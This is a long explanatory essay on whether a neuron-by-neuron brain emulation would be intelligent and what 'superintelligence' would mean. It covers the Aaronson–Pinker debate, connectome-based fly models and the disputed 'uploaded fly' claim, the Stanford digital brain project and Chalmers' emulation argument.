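# Would a neuron-by-neuron brain emulation be intelligent, and what would "superintelligence" then mean?

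## The thought experiment and the questions it raises

Whole brain emulation is the idea of copying a particular brain into a computer. The program would reproduce the brain's cells, their connections and their signals closely enough to behave as the original brain would, and for the same reasons. Nobody has done this for a human brain, but philosophers and computer scientists use the idea as a test case because it makes some vague questions fairly definite. If a computer reproduced a human brain neuron by neuron, would the result be intelligent? If someone then ran it a thousand times faster, or gave it many more neurons, would it count as "superintelligent", a term people usually reserve for an intellect far beyond the best human ones?

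Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, proposed a recent version of the thought experiment on his blog, in an exchange with the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker (2022) listed the exchange on his site on 27 June 2022.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

The exchange started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Aaronson, Pinker and several others had been arguing by email about whether larger versions of such models would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker thought the question was badly posed. He called "general intelligence" meaningless because he thinks intelligence is always relative to particular goals and surroundings. He made an exception for the statistical factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests, which he accepts as a measurement but not as a mechanism. Most descriptions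 of a generally intelligent machine struck him as circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way", for example, is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) conceded that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone of superintelligence, with which to answer such a charge. He offered an example instead. This is a fair reply, because one clear example is enough to show that a word has some use. People can be sure that a whale is large, for instance, without knowing exactly how big something must be to count as large.

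Aaronson's example is an AI that gives whatever answer Albert Einstein would have given in the same situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. If its makers gave it the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, Aaronson expects it would produce special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. This roughly matches the arithmetic. At a thousandfold speed, a year of thought takes just under nine hours, and the decade between the two theories takes less than four days. In one calendar year, the machine would do as much thinking as Einstein at his best would do in a thousand years.

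Aaronson needed only one method that would work in principle, and he chose simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. He granted that nobody knows the detailed structure of that brain, but called this irrelevant because the argument concerns what could exist, not what anyone can now recover. He proposed giving the emulation a comfortable simulated study and contact with living physicists, who could run experiments on request, to answer the worry that a brain in a computer would lack Einstein's surroundings. The emulated Einstein would wait about eighty-three years of his own time for the results of a month-long experiment.

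Aaronson then imagined emulations of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Steven Pinker, all running at the same thousandfold speed and able to work with thousands of sped-up copies of themselves and of other scientists and artists. He expected such a group to become the leading intellectual force on earth quite quickly, leaving the original humans little to do beyond understanding its output and putting it into practice. He admitted that the group would have limited power over the physical world and would not pursue just any goal, but he still thought the word "superintelligences" would fit them.

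Extending the thought experiment to many thinkers matters because one thinker might stop making progress, even with a thousand years to work. 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022), a blog post by a physicist, points out that Einstein's actual 76 years were already a partial test. He spent the last decades of them on a unified theory and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress. But a century of physicists produced the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, so the physicist thinks the argument works again if the machine simulates a whole population of scientists in which new talents keep appearing. That is a larger assumption than Aaronson's, because his list consists of fixed individuals and their copies.

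In the first comment under his post, Aaronson explained that he used Einstein, rather than an imagined machine better than Einstein at finding theories, because he did not want to posit anything that might turn out to be impossible. A brain like Einstein's is possible because one existed. If thinking is computation, a computer could do what that brain did, and Aaronson reasoned that a faster computer could do it a thousand times faster. The result would plainly count as superintelligent, so in his view whether anyone can achieve superintelligence becomes "merely" an engineering question. He did not expect AI to arrive by this route in practice. He expected AI developers to take some inspiration from brains and depart from them wherever that helped, as aircraft designers did with birds.

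### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell whose main function is to receive signals from other neurons and pass signals on. Excitatory signals push it towards firing, and inhibitory signals hold it back. When the push is strong enough, the neuron fires, producing a brief electrical pulse (an action potential, or spike) that travels towards other neurons. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength can change with use, which is a large part of how a brain learns.

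The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, each with up to about 10,000 connections (*Emerging memristive neurons for neuromorphic computing and sensing*). *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates the number of synapses by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of connections and halving the result, since every synapse joins two neurons. An average of 10,000 would give about 430 trillion synapses, but that average is surely too high, so the true total should be lower.

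Even the figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports only the claim that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains using the same technique points to an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the gap. This uncertainty hardly matters for copying one particular brain, because the copy would match that brain's own neuron count, not the average. It matters a little more when describing a brain as having "more neurons than a human", because the human average is uncertain by tens of billions.

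In one of the simplest schemes for emulating a brain neuron by neuron, called integrate-and-fire, the program stores a number for each neuron that represents its electrical charge. Each incoming spike raises or lowers that number by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Between spikes, the number drifts back towards a resting value. If it crosses a threshold, the program records a spike, resets the number, and delivers the spike to every neuron that the firing neuron connects to. The program does this for all the neurons over a tiny slice of simulated time, then moves to the next slice. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes far more detailed models, which track the individual channels through which charged particles enter and leave the cell, and treats how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs as an open empirical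 question.

Two features of this loop matter for the thought experiment. First, simulated time can pass faster or slower than real time, depending on the computer. If the computer simulates one second of brain activity in a millisecond, the emulation runs a thousand times faster than a normal brain. Second, a programmer can add neurons to the list, although the program then needs a rule for what they connect to.

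### The computational theory of mind

Even if the loop runs and the simulated spikes match the real ones, someone could still doubt that any thinking is happening. Aaronson addressed this doubt with an explicit assumption, saying that the simulation would work "provided we believe in the computational theory of mind".

According to the computational theory of mind, thinking is a kind of computation, so the right computation is thinking whatever hardware carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that defenders of the theory hold that the mind is literally a computing system, and that silicon chips, neurons or even pulleys and levers could in principle implement the same computation. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, gives the example of someone telephoning their mother. The message travels as vibrating air, as current in a wire,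 as light in a fibre and as air again, but it remains the same message. Similarly, one program can run on vacuum tubes or on transistors and do the same things for the same reasons.

To apply this to a brain, we have to say what the brain computes with, and spikes are the natural candidate. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) sets out one account on which a brain computes if one of its biological functions is to manipulate properties of spikes, such as their rate or timing, according to a step-by-step procedure. Other materials can carry sequences of signals with the same rate and timing, so a chip with the right organisation could carry out the same computation as a piece of brain tissue. Aaronson's argument relies on this to link the simulated neurons to Einstein's thoughts.

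Aaronson and Pinker shared the assumption, which Pinker had spent much of his 1997 book defending, but a reasonable person can deny it. Pinker's 2005 essay *So How Does the Mind Work?* lists the competing views: that intelligence comes from an immaterial soul, that it depends on the specific biochemistry of nerve tissue, that mental life makes sense only in terms of first-person experience, and that intelligence cannot be understood apart from what thoughts refer to or from a body in its surroundings. All but the first still have serious defenders. Colombo calls the theory both the main paradigm in cognitive science and one of the most contentious, and describes it as a cluster of positions whose holders disagree about what kind of computation is involved.

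A machine could give Einstein's answers if a computer can reproduce whatever in his brain caused them. Someone who thinks that computers never really think could accept this. The computational theory adds that the machine would be thinking when it gave those answers. How much of the theory a person has to accept for Aaronson's argument to work therefore depends on whether "intelligent" describes what a system does or what goes on inside it.

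### An exact copy, a faster copy, a larger brain

Aaronson's Einstein combines two ideas that are easier to judge separately, and discussions of superintelligence often add a third. The simplest is an *exact emulation*, in which a computer reproduces the causal workings of one person's brain at normal speed. A *sped-up emulation* goes through the same steps in the same order, but faster. An *enlarged brain* is an emulation with more neurons than the brain it started from, so it is no longer a copy of anyone's brain.

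In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (July 2022), Aaronson brought size into the exchange. He observed that the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy supply had all limited the human brain during evolution, and he asked why anyone should think it had come near the physical limits. The width of the birth canal would not limit a computer model.

Agreeing that an exact emulation would be intelligent leaves open whether speeding it up would make it more intelligent or only deliver the same intelligence sooner. In a comment under Aaronson's first post, Ernest Davis, one of the participants in the original email discussion, imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected special relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. There were many such scientists, and Davis suggested that by a measure like IQ they may have been no less intelligent than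 Einstein. An exact emulation of this man would be as intelligent as he was. Davis's intuition is that running it a thousand times faster would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough.

The African elephant suggests that the number of neurons in a brain is, on its own, a poor guide to intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that its brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer on which reasoning and planning heavily depend, has 5.6 billion neurons according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, against roughly 16 billion in the human cortex. The same review reports that elephants do less well than chimpanzees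 at using tools and recognising themselves in a mirror. An elephant brain is not a human brain with extra cells, and someone enlarging an emulated brain could put the new neurons anywhere. Even a person who calls the original brain intelligent would therefore still have to ask where the added neurons go and what they do there.

### Whether it could exist, what to call it, and whether anyone will build it

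People who argue about these cases often mix up three questions. Could such a system exist? If it did, would "intelligent" or "superintelligent" be the right word for it? And will anyone make one?

In the July post, Aaronson separated the first two questions. Pinker had compared superintelligence to a miracle, a perpetual motion machine and a square circle, which he described as things that one can define, and might even recognise on sight, but that are not physically realisable. Aaronson replied that the examples differ. People would know a perpetual motion machine if they saw one, so the term has a clear enough meaning, and physics rules the machine out. But they would not know what to look for in a square circle. He had taken Pinker to be saying that superintelligence was like the square circle. If it was more like the perpetual motion machine, then the disagreement was no longer about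 the word, and the relevant evidence would come from physics and biology.

The opposite mix-up is also possible. An engineer may be certain that a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain is possible and still not know whether to call it intelligent, because that depends on what the word means, which more neuroscience would not help decide.

Whether anyone will build such a system depends mostly on cost and motive. Pinker compared it to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s and which he thinks will almost certainly never arrive. Such a vacuum cleaner would break no law of physics, but it would be very hard to make and of doubtful use. He asked what engineering or economic incentive there could be to duplicate an entire human, even if someone knew how. Aaronson had already allowed for this answer in June, when he wrote that one could consistently accept his example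 as a clear case of superintelligence and still regard it as an amusing fantasy, unlikely to come true for millennia.

The present scale of the work gives that position some support. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 neurons in it and have fully checked 104 of them. But Zanichelli and colleagues also name motives missing from Pinker's question. Some scientists want a working model to understand memory and decision-making, and some clinicians want to try out psychiatric and neurological treatments on it. Either group could be satisfied with an emulation that doesn't copy a particular person and runs no faster than a brain.

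## What counts as an emulation of a brain

Aaronson's argument needs a computer that gives Einstein's answers because it works the way Einstein's brain worked. Many computer models match something about a brain without working like one, and researchers use two different words to keep the cases apart. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew the line in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues follow them. A *simulation* matches the outputs of the original, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but what happens inside it may be quite different. An *emulation* matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. (Not everyone uses the words this way. When the philosopher John Searle denied that simulating a brain reproduces its powers, he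 meant emulations too.)

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely generate a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory, or report that there isn't one. A diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so many different brains could have produced the same diary, and training on the text cannot determine which one did.

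Anyone who tried to build Aaronson's Einstein out of Einstein's papers would run into the same problem. A model trained on every word he had written by 1904 might be very convincing about the physics of 1904. Its makers would have no particular reason to expect his answers of 1905 from it, and those are the answers the thought experiment is about. (A simulation that matched Einstein in every possible situation, including new ones, isn't a contradiction. But it's hard to see how anyone could get one from a record of his outputs.)

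The phrase "at some chosen level of biological detail" is too loose, because at a coarse enough level almost any model of a brain does what the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues fix this by listing seven properties of brain models and stating what a "minimal brain emulation" needs for each.

| Property | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
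| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly those of the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Model of each neuron | None specified | Several compartments per neuron |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or finer |

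A model could meet all of these criteria and still make predictions that match a real brain poorly. How closely they match, which Zanichelli and colleagues call faithfulness, is a matter of degree.

### How much detail is enough

The integrate-and-fire model treats each neuron as a single point with one voltage. Real neurons have branches, and a branch can respond out of proportion to its input before any signal reaches the cell body. A compartment model therefore splits the neuron into connected pieces and gives each piece its own voltage. Models that track individual channels in the cell membrane are more detailed still, and in principle a model could include individual molecules and their changing shapes.

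An emulation might also need to include things outside this ladder. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Glia are brain cells that are not neurons, and some of them affect how synapses work. Gap junctions let current pass directly from one neuron to the next. Existing fly connectomes omit these electrical connections, as the neuroscientist Eve Marder notes in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, so a modeller who relies on such a map may miss many parallel pathways.

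For Aaronson's purposes, an emulation must also include plasticity, the change in connections with experience. A model of Einstein's brain with frozen synapses might respond like Einstein for a short while, but it could not develop general relativity because it could not retain what it had worked out the day before.

There is some direct evidence that leaving out biological detail matters. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fruit fly brain without neuromodulation. The model predicted that a cell type called Usnea was neither necessary nor sufficient for the fly to extend its proboscis (its feeding tube) towards sugar, but experiments on real flies had found that it was both. When the researchers blocked the production of neuropeptides, a class of chemical messenger, in those cells alone, the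 flies behaved as if the cells had been silent. So the part of Usnea's role that the model missed probably depends on chemistry that a wiring diagram doesn't record. But the model got most of its other predictions right with very crude neurons, which is evidence that an emulation can omit much of the detail, at least for simple reflexes.

Nobody knows where between these extremes the right level lies. The obvious way to find out would be to remove details one at a time from a working emulation and see when its behaviour changes, but nobody has a working emulation or the recordings to check one against. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and most are too slow to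 catch individual spikes. Several different settings of a model often fit even good recordings equally well, so researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and observe the effects. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing all of this in worms, young zebrafish and flies first, collecting far more detail than may be necessary and then working out which details were needed.

### What "exact" can mean for a noisy brain

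Even if researchers settle the right level of detail, "exact" can't mean that the copy and the original keep firing the same spikes forever. A spike that arrives at a synapse sometimes releases a chemical signal and sometimes doesn't, and one extra spike can change which others follow. If someone could rewind Einstein's brain to a given moment and let it run again, the second run would soon differ from the first, so it would be unreasonable to require a closer match from a copy.

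An emulation can match a brain statistically. If a real synapse passes on 30% of the spikes that reach it, the emulated synapse should too, though they need not be the same spikes. The emulated neurons' firing must also depend on each other and on sensory input as it does in the brain, so matching each neuron's average firing rate would not be enough. A reasonable test would present the same stimulus many times to the brain and to the emulation and compare the spread of responses. The emulation would pass if it differed from the brain no more than the brain differed from itself between trials.

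Noise in the brain slightly changes Aaronson's example of a machine that gives whatever answer Einstein would have given, because Einstein could have given various answers, some more likely than others. An emulation can be exact only in matching those probabilities, so one that reached special relativity a year late, or by another route, could still be exact.

### How far the work has got

An emulation requires more than a map of the brain's wiring. Researchers have had such a map for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. Forty years later, they have models that reproduce some of its basic behaviours in a simulated body, but none meets the requirements above.

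The largest complete brain map belongs to the fruit fly. The FlyWire Consortium's connectome of an adult female covers 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that software traced the cells and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the first version. A newer map of a male fly adds the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and covers over 166,000 neurons in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

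A mouse brain has around 70 million neurons. The largest piece densely mapped so far is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates that the whole project would take about five years and cost $100 million, thanks to better tissue expansion, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and automated tracing. This is an enthusiast's forecast, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way.

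Computing power is further along than measurement. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Each second of activity took about half a minute to compute. The team filled in most of the wiring from statistical rules, because no map of the whole mouse cortex exists. The run shows that a computer can handle a network of that size and detail, but the model isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

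In humans, the mapped piece is the cubic millimetre of cortex already described, about 0.00007% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also give 0.000001% in one table, but this must be a mistake because it would imply a brain volume of 100 litres.

### The fly model behind the headlines

Shiu and colleagues took an earlier version of the FlyWire map, with 127,400 neurons, and turned it into a running model with almost nothing added. It runs the integrate-and-fire loop described earlier, with two equations for every neuron $i$:

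$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's voltage and $g_i$ is the input it has recently received, which fades with time constant $\tau$. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts, the firing threshold is −45 millivolts, and the time constant $T$ for the drift back to rest is 20 milliseconds. Each time another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by an amount proportional to the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$. The jump is positive if $j$ is excitatory and negative if $j$ is inhibitory, which software had predicted from the microscope images. All neurons share the same constants, and the researchers had only one number to tune for the whole brain, the effect of a single synapse.

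The researchers then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. MN9 fired in all 100 runs with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. This control shows that the result depends on how the fly's neurons are connected and not just on having a large network of spiking units. The model also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to salt. Experiments on living flies confirmed the prediction.

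By the standards in the table, this model is still well short of an emulation. It has no plasticity, no neuromodulation, no electrical synapses and no differences in shape between neurons. All its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so switching on an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect on the others. Shiu and colleagues list these limits and do not call the model an emulation.

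### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Philip Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks through a sandy arena, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on 8 March, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The posts spread widely.

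Two days later the company explained how it worked, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The engineers had joined up existing pieces: Shiu's brain model, another group's model of the fly's visual system, and a virtual body called NeuroMechFly with 87 joints. The combined system runs in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. A leg touches sugar, for instance, or dust builds up on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
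2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands. Two of them steer, one sets forward speed, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

Microscopy of a fly's brain supplied the wiring, and an X-ray scan of a fly supplied the shape of the body. But the engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body, and they used only a small selection of the over 1,000 that run from a real fly's brain to its nerve cord. Most importantly, they took the leg movements from controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. The brain model can make the body go forward or turn left, but it doesn't coordinate the six legs, and the nerve cord that does this in a real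 fly is missing. The video also shows activity in the visual system, which Eon Systems concede is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

Neither Andregg's post nor the technical account explains the 91%. It almost certainly comes from Shiu's 2024 paper, where 91% of the 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Those were predictions about the brain model on its own, such as whether stimulating a certain cell type would make the proboscis move. They did not concern how closely a virtual fly's behaviour resembles a real one's.

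The number also makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types, most of which don't move the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 would move it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. It was therefore right 95% of the time, but answering "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. On the predictions outside the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one free parameter, but it isn't a measure of "behavior accuracy".

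Neuroscientists objected quickly. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School said that such a large claim needed a full description of the method and a comparison with real flies on clear measures. He added that "the fly does not fly." Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that the company was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths. This is a little too harsh, since the model uses a predicted transmitter for each neuron and estimates connection strengths from the number of synapses, although nobody has measured the actual strengths.

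The most damaging criticism concerns the body. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with its own walking controllers can hide the failures of the brain that steers it, because the controllers would turn even a badly timed signal into a normal-looking step. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it has no obvious reason to be hostile. The arena adds to the problem, because there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation thinks an emulation should be judged by whether its internal activity matches a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular, and that reaching the banana should count for very little.

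Andregg acknowledged in his original post that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the engineers couldn't trace its motor neurons, and that the fly couldn't form long-term memories. After the experts' criticism, he stood by the word "uploaded" but told The Verge that uploading isn't "a binary concept" and comes in levels. He also said that the team thinks the fly is conscious in a limited sense. Shiu was more cautious in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He agreed that the simulated fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. In its technical post, the company likewise warns readers not to treat the fly as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

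Andregg has a point about levels, since the definition of emulation refers to a chosen level of detail. But at any level, an emulation's behaviour has to come from the same causes as the original's. The virtual fly's walking doesn't, because nothing in the system corresponds to the circuits that produce walking in a real fly. Its decisions about when to feed or groom have a better claim to being emulated. The obvious test would be to shuffle the wiring, but Eon's post doesn't describe one. Given what shuffling did to Shiu's model, a virtual fly with shuffled wiring would probably still walk well but fail to start eating when it touched sugar. If so, the wiring does affect the fly's behaviour in the demonstration, but much less than a viewer of the video would naturally assume.

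### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, had already started a related experiment, and her team posted the results about two weeks after Eon's announcement. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly. They deliberately chose a pairing that makes no biological sense, since worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons controlling its leg muscles than a worm has neurons in total.

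The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the positions and movements of its joints. The researchers fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of what each neuron does in a worm. The activity then spread through the worm's 302 neurons according to its real wiring. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The researchers trained only this last network, using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real flies.

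The sphinx walked realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination close to those of living flies. Its worm neurons fired rhythmically, but the rhythm came from leg movements fed back to them. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the worm's wiring only supplied varied activity for the trained network to use, and that a random network would have worked as well. They don't report testing a random network, so the last claim is a well-founded expectation rather than a result.

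The journal eLife published the paper in August 2026 as a reviewed preprint that its authors had not yet revised. The journal's editors and reviewers called the work "valuable" and the evidence for the basic claim "solid". They thought people who build connectome simulations should pay attention to it, but also asked for more extensive analyses, a better account of the methods, and some discussion of the deeper difficulties of modelling brains.

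The sphinx differs somewhat from Eon's set-up. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces, but Eon's own post describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. In both systems, though, the walking comes from a component that learned it from real flies, and the connectome is upstream of that component.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence of emulation. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Lifelike walking is very likely if the brain model is accurate, but the sphinx shows that it is also very likely if the model is of a different animal's brain. Shiu's shuffling result is much better evidence for his model, because the correct wiring moved the proboscis and scrambled wiring almost never did.

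The lesson came up again in September 2026, when the release of the male fly connectome led to a wave of videos in which fly brains appeared to play computer games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track and couldn't play others, because it made little use of what it "saw". The new map includes the nerve cord, so a future model might at least try to generate walking from the fly's own circuits. Mineault considers getting the full loop to work in an intact connectome an open research problem.

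### Would Stanford's digital brain be an emulation?

A project at Stanford starts with recordings of brain activity instead of wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that researchers there plan to spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, and that questions remain about its feasibility and usefulness. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each of which will add another area of mental function to the model. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner records where brain activity occurs, and magnetic sensors record its timing in separate sessions. The plan resembles training a large language model on brain activity instead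 of text, a comparison also made in Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026).

A model trained on recordings can still be an emulation. Every serious plan for emulating a brain uses recordings to set the values that the wiring doesn't determine. The visual model that Eon borrowed combines measured wiring with training. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus and his colleagues fixed its connections from a fly connectome, trained 50 versions to detect motion, and found that their activity agreed almost entirely with data from 26 studies of living flies. Because the training couldn't change which neurons were connected, there was some reason to expect the right internal activity as well as the right output.

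Stanford's scanners can't provide that constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues gave non-invasive methods such as MRI little space in their report because these can't resolve single neurons or single spikes. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contained about 16,000 neurons, and a scan with a resolution near one cubic millimetre gives a single blurred value for all of them. A vast number of different circuits would produce the same scans. The diary had the same problem, though scans contain much more information. So the Stanford model, as planned, would be a simulation. If it captured how whole brain regions affect one another, someone could call it an emulation at the level of regions, but Aaronson's argument requires emulation at the level of neurons.

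"Digital twin" doesn't quite fit either, at least in the strict sense that Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues propose in a recent review. They reserve the term for a model of one living person that keeps changing as new measurements of that person arrive, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Stanford's own page calls the project "a predictive model of the human brain", which is a better description. Such a model might help a doctor choose a treatment, but any answer it gave about a volunteer's childhood would be made up if the scans hadn't captured the memory.

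## What intelligence means, and whether an exact emulation has it

Suppose that someone did build an exact emulation of a human brain. The philosopher David Chalmers used this possibility to argue that machines as intelligent as people will eventually exist. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
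3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless some "defeater" gets in the way.

He uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from doing what they are able to do, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a lack of interest. Pinker's doubt about motives falls under lack of interest, so Pinker could accept the whole argument and still expect nobody to build an emulation.

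The first premise means only that the brain is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Other organs appear to be machines in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to treat the brain differently. For the second premise, he argues that a computer can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, and that one way to emulate a machine is to simulate its smallest parts closely enough.

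Both premises have opponents. John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. Penrose thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, but these are still physical processes, and engineers might learn to build devices that use them. Chalmers's conclusion could therefore hold even if Penrose is right, but Aaronson's example would fail, because his Einstein is a program and no program could exactly emulate a brain. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, which engineers might be unable to copy. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness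 but finds little evidence for this one.

Searle denied the third premise, as did Ned Block in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). They held that someone could emulate a brain without making anything that had a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he sets their objections aside by stipulating that, for this argument, intelligence is purely a matter of behaviour and behavioural dispositions. He does this because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were really thinking. The stipulation makes the premise almost true by definition, because he only counts something as an emulation if it reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. This is enough for someone worried about what the machines will do, but it can't settle whether "intelligent" is the right word for them, because it assumes an answer to that question.

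### Turing's test and universal intelligence

Chalmers's stipulation is one instance of a more general argument. Some definitions of intelligence depend only on a system's inputs and outputs, so by these definitions two systems that respond to every input in the same way are equally intelligent. An exact emulation responds to every input as the brain does. By any such definition, it is therefore exactly as intelligent as the brain. ("Responds in the same way" has to cover situations that never arise, and because brains are noisy, it means giving each possible response with the same probability.)

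This argument doesn't depend on measuring the brain's intelligence. A copy running at normal speed meets any behavioural criterion for intelligence that the original meets. This partly answers Pinker, who told Aaronson that nobody can say what counts as intelligent without a criterion.

The best-known criterion of this kind comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015) describes this as a behaviourist definition of intelligence meant to apply to both people and machines. Turing was more cautious. As Block points out, he proposed replacing the question of whether machines think, and he was willing to treat passing as enough for a positive verdict without requiring every thinking machine to pass.

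In a Turing test between an emulation and its original, the judge could only guess which was which. Against another person, the emulation would pass as often as its original would, and people sometimes fail. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter mention a human who failed because a judge thought that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". An emulated Einstein might fail in the same way if the conversation turned to physics.

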